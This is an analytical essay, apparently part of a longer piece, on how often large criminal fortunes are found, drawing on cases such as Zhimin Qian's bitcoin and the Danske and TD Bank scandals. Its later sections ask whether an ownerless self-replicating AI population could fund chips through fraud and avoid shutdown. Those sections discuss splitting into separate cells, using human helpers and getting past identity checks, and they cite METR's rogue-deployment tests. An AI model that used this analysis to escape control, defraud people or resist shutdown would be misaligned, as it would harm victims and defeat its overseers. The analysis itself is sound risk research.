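The law can also hold up money that nobody disputes was stolen. After the KelpDAO freeze, people with American judgments against North Korea, for terrorism and other harms, served a restraining notice on Arbitrum to claim the $70 million. Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* describes two sets of claimants with awards of $169 million and $378 million. The company behind Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, asked a court to lift the notice, arguing that thieves never gain lawful ownership of what they steal, but the hackers don't get the money back under either outcome.

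Agents found the keys in the Bitfinex case because they had a suspect to search, but arrests seem less effective against a laundering network. China prosecuted 3,032 people in 2024 in cases of laundering through cryptocurrency, according to Coinspeaker's *Chainalysis* (2026), and the Chinese-language networks still processed $16.1 billion in 2025. They might have processed much more without the prosecutions, but new launderers can replace the ones in prison as long as clients keep paying.

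The authorities can take criminal money without arresting anyone if an issuer or an exchange has already frozen it. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, a case that began in 2020, the government asked the US District Court for the District of Columbia for 145 accounts tied to alleged North Korean hacks. Nobody came forward to defend them, and the judge ordered forfeiture by default in March 2024. Law360's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’* (2026) reports that another judge in Washington did the same on 11 March 2026 with frozen cryptocurrency from an alleged North Korean theft. Such cases are easier for the state when the holder can't appear in court, as an AI population without an owner presumably couldn't. Bitcoin in a private wallet is harder to seize from such a holder, because there is nobody to question and no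 house to search for the keys.

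## Whether a larger fortune is more likely to be found

Size might give a fortune away even if most criminal money escapes notice. The official percentages can't settle this, because they are averages. Europol estimated that EU courts confiscate €1.2 billion of the €110 billion that criminals make in a year. Imagine that €10 billion of that belongs to a few very rich criminals and €100 billion to everybody else. At least three very different situations would produce the same total:

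| Who loses money | Lost from large fortunes (€10bn) | Lost by everybody else (€100bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody, at the same rate | €0.11bn (1.1%) | €1.09bn (1.1%) |
| Only the very rich | €1.2bn (12%) | nothing |
| Only everybody else | nothing | €1.2bn (1.2%) |

Even if only the very rich lose money, the 12% doesn't show how likely a large fortune is to be found. Each large fortune might lose about an eighth of its value, in which case the authorities have noticed all of them. Or one in eight might lose everything while the other seven stay hidden.

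### Why size might expose a fortune

Some reporting rules apply only above a certain amount. In the United States, the threshold is $10,000 for cash transactions, and Americans must also report foreign accounts worth more than that. A street dealer who banks a few thousand dollars stays below both limits. Somebody with $5 million in banknotes would need more than 500 deposits to stay below the cash limit, and Judge and Kashyap note that Congress banned splitting up transactions for this purpose. These rules expose a person with $1 million more than a person with $1,000, but the thresholds are so low that a person with $1 billion is probably not much more exposed than the person with $1 million.

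Large sums may also have to go through more closely supervised channels. It would be hard to move hundreds of millions of dollars through America's weakly supervised money-transfer firms without standing out. Buying an expensive house involves lawyers and banks, who have to ask where the money came from. Someone with £20 million also needs a convincing explanation for it, such as a business or an inheritance, whereas a waiter with £2,000 in savings does not.

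More money usually means more dealings with other people, and each one is a chance for somebody to become suspicious. If every dealing has the same small chance *p* of raising suspicion, and the chances are independent, then over *n* dealings:

$$\text{chance of being noticed at least once} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In an invented example where each payment independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected, the chance of being detected at least once is 9.5% after 100 payments and 99.3% after 5,000, so a tiny risk per payment can become near-certainty for somebody who makes enough of them.

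A larger fortune doesn't necessarily involve more dealings, because the number depends on how the owner uses the money. A billion dollars in bitcoin can sit at one address for years without any. A rich criminal may also be able to pay to reduce *p*. If a cooperating bank cuts it to one in 100,000, the risk over 5,000 dealings falls to 4.9%.

Investigators also have more reason to persist when the sum is large. A police force can justify years of work on £300 million, but it would probably drop a case about £30,000 after a few enquiries.

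### Zhimin Qian's bitcoin

Zhimin Qian and others set up an investment company, Lantian Gerui, in China in March 2014. By early 2017, when the fraud came to light, more than 128,000 people had invested the equivalent of £4.6 billion, according to Southwark Crown Court's *Sentencing Remarks* (2025). The company returned a significant part of this. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Two people imprisoned for their key roles* puts the losses at about £600 million and the amount Qian converted into bitcoin at £20.2 million.

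Qian left China in July 2017 and reached Britain in September under a false name. The laptop that held the bitcoin wallet was in Thailand, and an assistant, Jian Wen, then fetched it. Qian held about 70,000 bitcoin on arrival, which the judge valued at around £305 million.

She lived in a large house in Hampstead and spent lavishly for about a year. She and Wen tried to buy three London properties, valued at £4.5 million, £12.5 million and £23.5 million. They had trouble turning enough bitcoin into cash, and the firms involved asked questions that the anti-money-laundering rules require. In 2018 the police received intelligence that somebody was trying to turn criminal assets into money in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Man and woman jailed for their roles in multibillion-pound fraudulent Bitcoin scheme* does not name the source, but the intelligence probably came from the property deals.

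On 10 October 2018, police told Wen about an order freezing money that a law firm was holding for a property purchase. Three weeks later they searched the Hampstead house, where they met Qian without realising who she was. The next day they took the laptop from a safe deposit box. These first seizures came more than four years after the fraud began and about 13 months after Qian arrived in Britain. Police recovered the coins in the wallets they seized from Qian much later, between June 2021 and September 2025.

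Qian disappeared. In February 2024, a wallet dormant for five years sent 8.2 bitcoin to the exchange account of Seng Hok Ling, who was helping her launder money. Police were still watching the wallet. Surveillance of Ling led them to a house in York, and they arrested Qian on 22 April 2024. She had four more wallets, worth over £62 million. She pleaded guilty in September 2025, and in November the judge sentenced her to 11 years and eight months in prison.

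Police have recovered more than 61,000 of Qian's bitcoin. The judge put her holding in October 2018 at 71,417, so if both counts are right, police have about 85% of it. She may have spent, lost or hidden the other 10,000 or so.

Eight years after the first searches, Britain's largest cryptocurrency seizure hasn't led to a final confiscation, and no court has decided who owns the recovered coins. High Court's *Order* (2026) records that a judge froze them in December 2023 under civil recovery law, and lists 2,594 people claiming a share. Many more have since joined, and The Block cites a count of about 16,000. On 12 October 2026, the High Court ruled that Chinese law determines whether the investors own any of the bitcoin. They must show that particular property belongs to them, because being owed money by the fraudsters isn't enough. Lawyers for some of them plan to appeal. EconoTimes' *Tianjin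 Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports that a Chinese court has also accepted a request to confiscate the coins.

### What made Qian visible

Owning a fortune seems to have done little to expose Qian. She paid an average of about £302 for each bitcoin, and in October 2026 the seized coins were worth roughly £62,000 each, about 200 times as much. This growth required no further payments or customers. A fortune can therefore grow without more dealings, at least when it is held in an asset that rises in price.

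Trying to spend a lot at once was much riskier. Attempts to buy the three London properties, for a total of £40.5 million, failed. Smaller conversions succeeded even after the police had searched the house. Southwark Crown Court's *Sentencing Remarks* (2024) describe a wallet that received 150 bitcoin in 2019. Over about a year, Wen moved 116.6 of them, worth about £810,000, partly by selling them to strangers for cash and partly through a man with companies in Switzerland and Dubai. She used some of the money to buy two properties in Dubai, which she later sold. When she was sentenced, nobody knew where the proceeds were.

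The sums Wen moved were about 2% of the value of the London properties. The Dubai purchases also differed because they went through somebody who, in the judge's words, "would not ask too many questions". Wen had to complete forms about the source of her wealth there too, but the purchases still went ahead. So whether such questions catch a buyer may depend on how much the person asking wants to know the answer.

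The payment that led to Qian's arrest was smaller still, at 8.2 bitcoin, or about 0.01% of what she had held in 2018. Police noticed it only because they already knew the wallet, so even a small payment may be risky once investigators have identified a holding. The original size of the fortune probably also mattered, because it gave the police a reason to keep watching for five years.

### What a large fortune can buy

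Qian also used her money to protect herself. She rewarded Wen generously, rented homes in other people's names and employed staff whose contracts required them to keep her identity and whereabouts secret. This probably helped her avoid arrest for five and a half years after the first search.

But Qian's helpers also exposed her. In 2020, police found a notebook at Wen's home containing the recovery words for one of Qian's wallets, and they later seized the 33.9 bitcoin left in that wallet. Police found Qian by following Ling, and the PIN he gave them for his phone gave them access to another of her wallets. The Crown Prosecution Service (2026) reports that a court has since ordered Ling to pay £5.6 million, about twice what the coins he laundered were worth when he handled them.

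A bank can give better cover than a few assistants, because it can make a suspicious payment look routine to other banks. Danske Bank, the largest in Denmark, acquired an Estonian branch when it bought Sampo Bank in 2007. The Copenhagen law firm Bruun & Hjejle investigated the branch for Danske in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), and ACAMS's *Danske Bank alleges former staff knowingly assisted money launderers* summarises the findings. Between 2007 and 2015, 15,000 customers who neither lived nor did business in Estonia made 9.5 million payments worth €200 billion through the branch, and just under a quarter of the incoming transfers came from Russia.

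The investigators did not establish that the whole €200 billion was laundered, though it is often treated that way. They examined 6,200 customers and judged the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but the bank could not give an accurate estimate, according to ERR News' *Audit*. The total also counts payments rather than wealth, so it may include the same euro more than once.

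American prosecutors said that Danske's Estonian branch attracted clients by telling them they could move large sums with little oversight, and that its employees used shell companies to hide who owned the money (*Danske Bank pleads guilty to resolve long-running Estonia money-laundering probe*). The bank also misled American banks so that it could keep its dollar accounts with them. It processed $160 billion through these accounts for the non-resident customers, according to the US Department of Justice.

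This cover was cheap. Danske estimated that its gross income from these customers was about €200 million, or 0.1% of what they moved. Professional launderers charge 5–20%. Even if only a tenth of the payments were criminal and all the income came from the customers making them, the bank would have earned 1% of the criminal money. Customers may also have paid others for shell companies, and perhaps bribed employees, so their total costs were probably higher. Still, the comparison suggests that hiding money can become cheaper per euro as the amounts grow.

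The size of the flows eventually attracted attention, but mostly to the branch. The flows were more than nine times Estonia's GDP, according to the campaign group Global Witness. JP Morgan ended its relationship with the branch in 2013 because of concerns about these customers. By February 2014, internal audits, a whistleblower and regulators had alerted Danske to illicit transactions, according to Eesti.ca's *Danske Bank pleads guilty to money-laundering in Estonia* (2022). Danske had taken over the branch about seven years earlier.

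So the risks to customers of one bank are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. While the bank neglects its checks, thousands of payments may pass without raising suspicion. When somebody examines the branch, they can check all the payments together. Customers who had already moved their money elsewhere might still escape, because tracing a payment through old records doesn't recover the money.

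Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022 and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. That is about 1.3% of the $160 billion, close to Europol's average, but the bank paid it, so the customers could have kept everything they moved.

The scandal was large in total, but each customer moved an average of about €13 million over nine years, in payments averaging about €21,000. Some must have moved far more, but these averages are better evidence that people with millions could hide in a friendly bank than that someone with billions could.

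TD Bank in the United States pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering. It admitted that its automated system did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. The largest moved more than $470 million and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

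Nearly all of the unmonitored $18.3 trillion must have been ordinary business. The networks' money equaled about 0.004% of it, so even hundreds of millions of dollars can be a tiny part of what a big bank handles. The networks were eventually noticed, since prosecutors were able to describe them, but the bank's size protected them for years at a cost that was small compared with the sums involved.

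### Why the known cases can mislead

Figures on seizures by size would be better evidence than a few cases, but they need to be compared with figures on criminal wealth by size. In the Home Office's latest figures, restraint orders of £1 million or more made up 72% of the value restrained. That may be because rich criminals have most of the money rather than because they are easier to catch.

For example, suppose British criminals hold £10 billion, an invented figure. If holdings of £1 million or more total £4 billion, the courts restrained 12% of the money in large holdings and 3% of the rest. If those holdings total £9 billion, the courts restrained 5% of the money in them and 19% of the rest, and the same orders would mean that smaller holdings are much more exposed.

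The records that could help answer this are poor. Europol's analysts cited research showing that some countries could not link their databases of frozen and confiscated assets, because the entries shared no reference number. Nobody could use those records to check whether the state eventually confiscated a large frozen fortune. Records of cash and houses were also usually more complete than records of companies and shares. Rich criminals presumably keep more of their money in companies, so official statistics may miss more of what happens to their fortunes.

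Publicised cases have a different problem because large seizures get more coverage. If there were 1,000 hoards of €1 million and 10 of €1 billion, and police found 10% of each, they would find 100 small hoards and one large one. Newspapers would cover the billion-euro seizure for weeks and barely mention the other 100, so a reader would conclude that larger hoards are more likely to be found, even though police found the same share of each.

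Fortunes that nobody finds lead to no court cases, so we can't tell from court documents what share the authorities find. Qian's bitcoin and the three big American seizures (from the Bitfinex thieves, James Zhong and Prince Group) are four fortunes that ended up with the authorities. Those four are 80% of the total if five such fortunes existed, but 1% if 400 did.

Agents seized Zhong's coins nine years after the theft, and the Bitfinex coins after more than five. Since discovery can take that long, the authorities have probably not yet found every fortune that criminals made in the last decade. We can't tell from these delays how many fortunes will never be found.

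Selection bias also weakens the evidence from Danske and TD. Both banks hid customers successfully for a time, but the public knows about them because the cover eventually failed. Other banks may have hidden customers better, or there may be few such banks left. The known cases therefore can't show how reliable a friendly bank is, just as Qian's arrest can't show how much a large fortune raises the risk of being caught.

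One way to reduce this bias is to look only at thefts that victims reported immediately, before anyone knew whether the money would be found. Four of the thefts described earlier qualify, and they show no clear effect of size. The share seized, frozen or recovered was 79% for Bitfinex ($71 million stolen), 24% for KelpDAO ($292 million), about 5% for Bybit ($1.5 billion) and 46% for Binance ($6.3 billion).

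Four cases are too few to rule out an effect, and Bitfinex is probably in the group only because agents solved it. The comparison also measures only the recovery of money already known to be stolen. Nobody has a similar list of fortunes that began without a victim's report, so nobody can count how many of those stayed hidden.

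## Whether wealth would force an ownerless AI population into view

Several of the people in these cases lost their money through human habits. James Zhong kept his keys in a popcorn tin at home, the Bitfinex thief stored his in an online account, and Zhimin Qian tried to buy mansions. An ownerless AI population would not need a home and probably would not buy mansions, but it would have to buy or rent expensive chips from someone for every running copy. People who have studied the question disagree about whether paying for those chips would expose such a population.

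### The argument that little would stop the growth

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in November 2024. The term describes AI agents that copy themselves onto new computers, earn the money to pay for those computers and keep running without human control. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing.

METR's example of a source of income was business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to pay into the wrong account. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The authors disagreed about whether the agents would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip for data centres.

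Ånestrand (2025) turned the idea into a detailed story in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, one forecaster's variation on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. In the story, a developer releases a capable model in mid-2026 for anyone to download, and people send out copies with some cryptocurrency and instructions to earn more. About 100,000 uncontrolled copies are running by November 2026, and about a million by April 2027. Some 70% of the first 100,000 exist to make money, and they spend most of what they earn on more computing power.

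Many of these copies still send part of their income to whoever launched them. Investigators could trace that money to a person in the usual way, so only the copies that keep all their income are fully ownerless.

In the story, a cloud company notices in early 2027 that several accounts are buying a lot of computing power with cryptocurrency and running unusually heavy work. It realises the customer may be an AI. If it told the authorities, it would probably lose the equipment or the income without compensation, so the company, or an employee acting alone, copies the model and sells access to it. Governments later force cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly, but many agents get past the checks, often with human help.

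This is a forecast, and the numbers are one person's estimates. But the cloud company's behaviour is believable, since staff at Danske's Estonian branch and at TD Bank also had reasons to keep a suspicious customer. If sellers of computing power behave the same way, the population's spending could reveal it to someone who doesn't want to stop it. Ånestrand also told a reader that the population in the story could hardly exceed a few million copies because the model is so large, so chips limit its growth even though detection mostly fails.

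### The argument that chips are the weak point

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, gave the opposite answer when discussing an earlier essay on the same danger. His remarks appear in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his contributions to a forum for AI safety researchers. He accepted that it's hard to stop AI agents from making money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. He added that the more labour agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down.

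Chips probably differ from other purchases, because a large amount of AI computing has to come from somebody with a lot of suitable hardware, whereas fraud can reach victims through any bank in any country. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that companies renting out computing power already track each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at any time. Cutting off an AI agent stops the copies running on that company's machines, while a fraudster whose bank account is frozen is still free to open another.

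Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher, replied to Ngo that the world is full of chips that nobody tracks, in data centres and gaming computers. Wijk said he could buy or rent them from dozens of places with hardly any identity checks, and that agents could recruit people to buy for them. He added that even if the United States and its allies clamped down, agents could still get chips through a few countries with looser rules. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, doubted that governments could easily control even the lawful market, because they would have to watch people who buy or rent a single machine with eight H100s.

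Wijk conceded that it is certainly possible to limit the scale of such agents, and that without a slowdown in AI development or some similar obstacle, they probably couldn't compete with lawful companies that have many more chips. So he and Ngo disagree mostly about whether the world could get rid of the agents entirely, and much less about whether it could keep them small. The second question matters more for a population trying to grow rich, because money is of little use to it if nobody will sell it more chips.

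It is less clear that anyone has the job of keeping them small. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks for cloud customers, modelled on those of banks. The checks would apply above a threshold chosen to catch companies that train the most advanced models. The proposal deliberately left out computing power used to run finished models. An ownerless population would mostly be running finished models, so it could stay outside such a scheme even if every cloud company complied.

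A forum post, *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, suggests that Amazon's cloud staff might not believe a report of a rogue AI on their servers, and might doubt that they have the legal right to cut off the customer. The legal problem seems smaller, because a customer who signed up under a false name has probably broken the contract. Persuading the staff could take longer, especially if the customer pays on time.

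### What 10,000 chips would cost

Running 10,000 chips for a year takes 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 365 days). Rental prices depend on the seller, contract length and demand, so the table uses three assumed prices.

The table compares the bill with two amounts from human crime. The first is what victims lost to business email fraud in 2025. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, gives $3 billion, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives a more exact $3.05 billion. The second is the $3.6 billion in bitcoin that American agents seized in the Bitfinex case.

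| Assumed price per chip-hour | Yearly bill for 10,000 chips | Share of reported email-fraud losses | Years the Bitfinex seizure would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $87.6m | 2.9% | 41 |
| $2 | $175.2m | 5.7% | 21 |
| $4 | $350.4m | 11.5% | 10 |

Agents that took 5% of the reported losses would get about $152 million a year. That would pay for the 10,000 chips only if each chip cost less than about $1.74 an hour. At $2, it would pay for about 8,700 chips, or between 7,000 and 8,300 if professional launderers took their usual 5–20%.

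METR's "hundreds of millions" therefore looks a little high against the FBI's figure, since 5% comes to $200 million only if the market is worth $4 billion. The true market may well be that big. As CyberScoop notes, the FBI counts only the crimes reported to it, and nobody knows how many victims don't report. Agents also wouldn't have to stick to one kind of fraud. Victims reported $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud in 2025, and 5% of that would cover the chips at any of the three prices. The 5% is an assumption, though, and a newcomer might struggle to win that share from experienced criminals.

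This much fraud would also create witnesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints in 2025 about fraud that involved AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. These were presumably human criminals using AI tools. At that average, agents would need about 4,400 victims a year, or 12 a day, to raise $175 million. The FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025, so the extra ones would add less than half a per cent, too few to notice in the totals. But each victim could give the police a bank account or a cryptocurrency address to trace.

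At $2 an hour, the yearly bill is about a twentieth of the Bitfinex seizure and less than an eightieth of the $15 billion in seized Prince Group bitcoin. A population could therefore reach METR's danger level without ever owning a fortune as large as either one. It could spend its income on chips almost as fast as it earned it, leaving perhaps only a few million dollars to find at any given moment.

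But the AI population would have to keep spending about $480,000 a day. Over a year, that comes to roughly three times the price of the London houses that Qian failed to buy, and her attempt to buy them was probably what first drew the police's attention to her.

A single large theft could replace years of fraud. At $2 an hour per chip, the roughly $1.4 billion that the Bybit hackers kept would pay for the chips for about eight years. The agents would still have to find sellers willing to take money from a theft that every exchange had heard about.

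### Which lessons from human criminals carry over

The threat of prison does not work on software, and an arrest can't stop a population of copies. Police found Qian by following a man to a house in York, but they could not catch an AI population that way. They could still switch off machines, but switching off one copy would leave the others running, whereas a fraud ring that loses its leader often loses the person who holds the keys.

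Storing a copy of an AI that isn't running costs almost nothing, so a population could in principle shut itself down for years and leave its coins untouched, as the Bitfinex thief did with most of his. It would then be nearly impossible to notice, but it wouldn't be earning or copying itself either. A human criminal can live modestly without spending the fortune, but agents would need computing power to do anything at all.

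When investigators follow a human's coins, they hope to reach an exchange that knows the customer's name. When they follow an agent's coins, the most useful place to reach is the seller of computing power, which knows which machines the customer is using. Those machines have to exist even if the customer's name is false. Police who seize one may also find the agent's messages, its records and perhaps its cryptocurrency keys, stored as files. Ling gave the police the PIN for his phone, but with a server they might not need anyone's cooperation, though a careful agent may not keep everything in one place.

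The population would be many copies on many machines, not a single criminal as assumed so far, so investigators could find some copies and miss the rest. Suppose each installation needs 64 H100s, a plausible figure for a very large model. Then 10,000 chips would make 156 installations. If each installation paid one bill a month, and each payment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising suspicion, there would be 1,872 payments a year and about an 85% chance that at least one raised suspicion. But on average fewer than two payments a year would do so, and more than 150 installations would carry on as before.

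In this example, the public would probably learn within a year or two that the population existed, but the population would survive. It could replace two lost installations for about $2.2 million a year, little more than 1% of its total costs.

The example assumes that finding one installation doesn't help investigators find the others, which probably understates the agents' risk of being found. Copies of one model would tend to make the same choices and might use the same suppliers or pay from connected addresses, so one discovery could expose many installations, as happened with the customers of Danske's Estonian branch. If the first discovery led investigators to half of the other 155 installations, the population would lose about 78 at once.

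Wijk expected that agents could prevent this by working as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and pointed out that states have found it very hard to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks completely. This seems right about survival, but truly separate cells can't easily pool their money, because each transfer between them is a link that somebody can trace. The population would be 156 small operations, each with a computing bill of about $1.1 million a year. Each would look no richer than an ordinary small company, and none could easily use the wealth of the whole.

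The largest difference from human criminals may be legal, because an AI agent cannot lawfully own a company or a bank account. A launderer often hides behind somebody else's name but could use their own, while an agent always needs a real person's name, a stolen identity or an invented one. Beneficial ownership rules require a company to identify the person who ultimately controls it, and a company run by an ownerless AI cannot do so truthfully. At every proper identity check, the agent therefore has to lie, find a human helper or give up.

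Human helpers bring back many of the risks the agents would otherwise avoid. Police could arrest them, offer them shorter sentences or seize their notebooks, as they did with Qian's assistant. Helpers who didn't know that their employer was an AI could still hand over addresses, passwords and delivery details. A helper who did know might steal the money, expecting that the employer couldn't complain to the police. A bitcoin wallet can rise in value without involving anybody, but agents would need more helpers as they acquired more hardware and accounts, so the risk would grow with that kind of wealth.

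### What tests of AI agents have found

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself and survive. The best models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks, which is some evidence that customer checks would slow down an ownerless AI population. However, AI developers have since replaced the models tested, and an agent that can't pass a check may be able to pay a person to pass it.

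METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including some that the public could not use. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

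METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an opponent's actions than at writing software. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

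These results do not transfer directly to a population outside an AI company. The company owns the machines, keeps the logs and can search all of them, so it is a much better investigator than a police force that has to ask dozens of cloud companies for records. But agents inside a company use computing power that the company has already paid for, while agents outside would have to earn money, pass identity checks and find sellers. METR's results are good evidence that agents made mistakes under scrutiny in early 2026, but weaker evidence that anybody outside would have been looking.

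The results also call for caution because the companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and could remove confidential details. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing it left out was important to its conclusions. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so agents may not stay bad at hiding for long. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

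### Taking the money when there is nobody to charge

A court can't convict a piece of software, and if no human controls the software there may be nobody else to put on trial. In countries that allow confiscation without a conviction, the state can still bring a case against the property.

In the American version, prosecutors file a complaint that identifies the property and explains its connection to a crime. The court then has them notify potential owners, often by public notice. Anyone who wants the property must come forward by a deadline and show a legal interest in it. If nobody does, the judge can order forfeiture by default, as happened with the accounts tied to alleged North Korean hacks.

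An ownerless AI would be at a disadvantage in such a case because it isn't a legal person, so it presumably couldn't file a claim or hire a lawyer to file one. A human helper could claim to own the money, but would then have to explain to a court where it came from, and would give prosecutors a suspect. Chen Zhi, who says the Prince Group bitcoin case should be dismissed, has lawyers and can at least make the government defend its evidence, but nobody would do that for the AI.

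But the method reaches only money that somebody has already found and can control, which excludes bitcoin whose keys the police don't have. Court cases are also slow. The North Korean accounts case took about four years, and in that time a population using 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would spend about $700 million. Money that an exchange has frozen will still be there when the judge decides, but the agents would have spent most of the rest on computing they had already used.

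Prosecutors also have to connect the property to a crime. That should be possible if the agents have defrauded thousands of people, and some of the victims may claim the money themselves. It is harder if the agents have never stolen anything.

### If the money were honest

Agents might earn money honestly by writing software or answering customers' questions online. Detection that relies on recognising money as criminal would miss this income. Nobody would complain to the police, so investigators would have no stolen coins to follow. Banks look for payments that don't fit what they know about a customer, and payments for software would fit a small software company.

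The identity behind the account would still be a problem. In many countries it is an offence to open a bank account with a false identity, and the company's tax returns would name an owner who doesn't exist or has no control over it. Prosecutors might use such offences to go after money that the agents had otherwise earned honestly. But someone would first have to notice, and police who already lack the staff to pursue fraud may not spend much time on a business with satisfied customers.

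AI agents without an owner probably wouldn't become rich. Companies already sell the work of AI agents, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing power. Suppose a lawful company rents a chip for $2 an hour and sells an hour of its agent's work for $2.10. Ownerless agents would probably have higher costs, because sellers who don't ask questions can charge extra and human helpers want a share. If their costs came to $2.50 an hour, they would lose 40 cents on every hour sold at $2.10. They could make a profit only if they did better work than commercial agents, or sold something that lawful companies refuse to sell.

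The few direct tests of agents earning money have gone poorly too. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about METR's findings, describes a test in which the model Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. In four attempts it made nothing. In a separate experiment by the company Andon Labs, an AI managed a shop in San Francisco. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. Four short attempts and one shop don't prove much, and later models may do better. But at $2 an hour per chip, agents have to earn $48 a day for each chip to keep running.

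Investment could make up for poor earnings, at least for agents that started early and were lucky. If agents had saved £10,000 from honest work and bought bitcoin at the average price Qian paid, their coins would have been worth about £2 million in October 2026. In the meantime they would have needed no customers and had no victims looking for them. The £2 million would pay for one installation of 64 chips for a little over two years, if they found somebody willing to rent them the chips.
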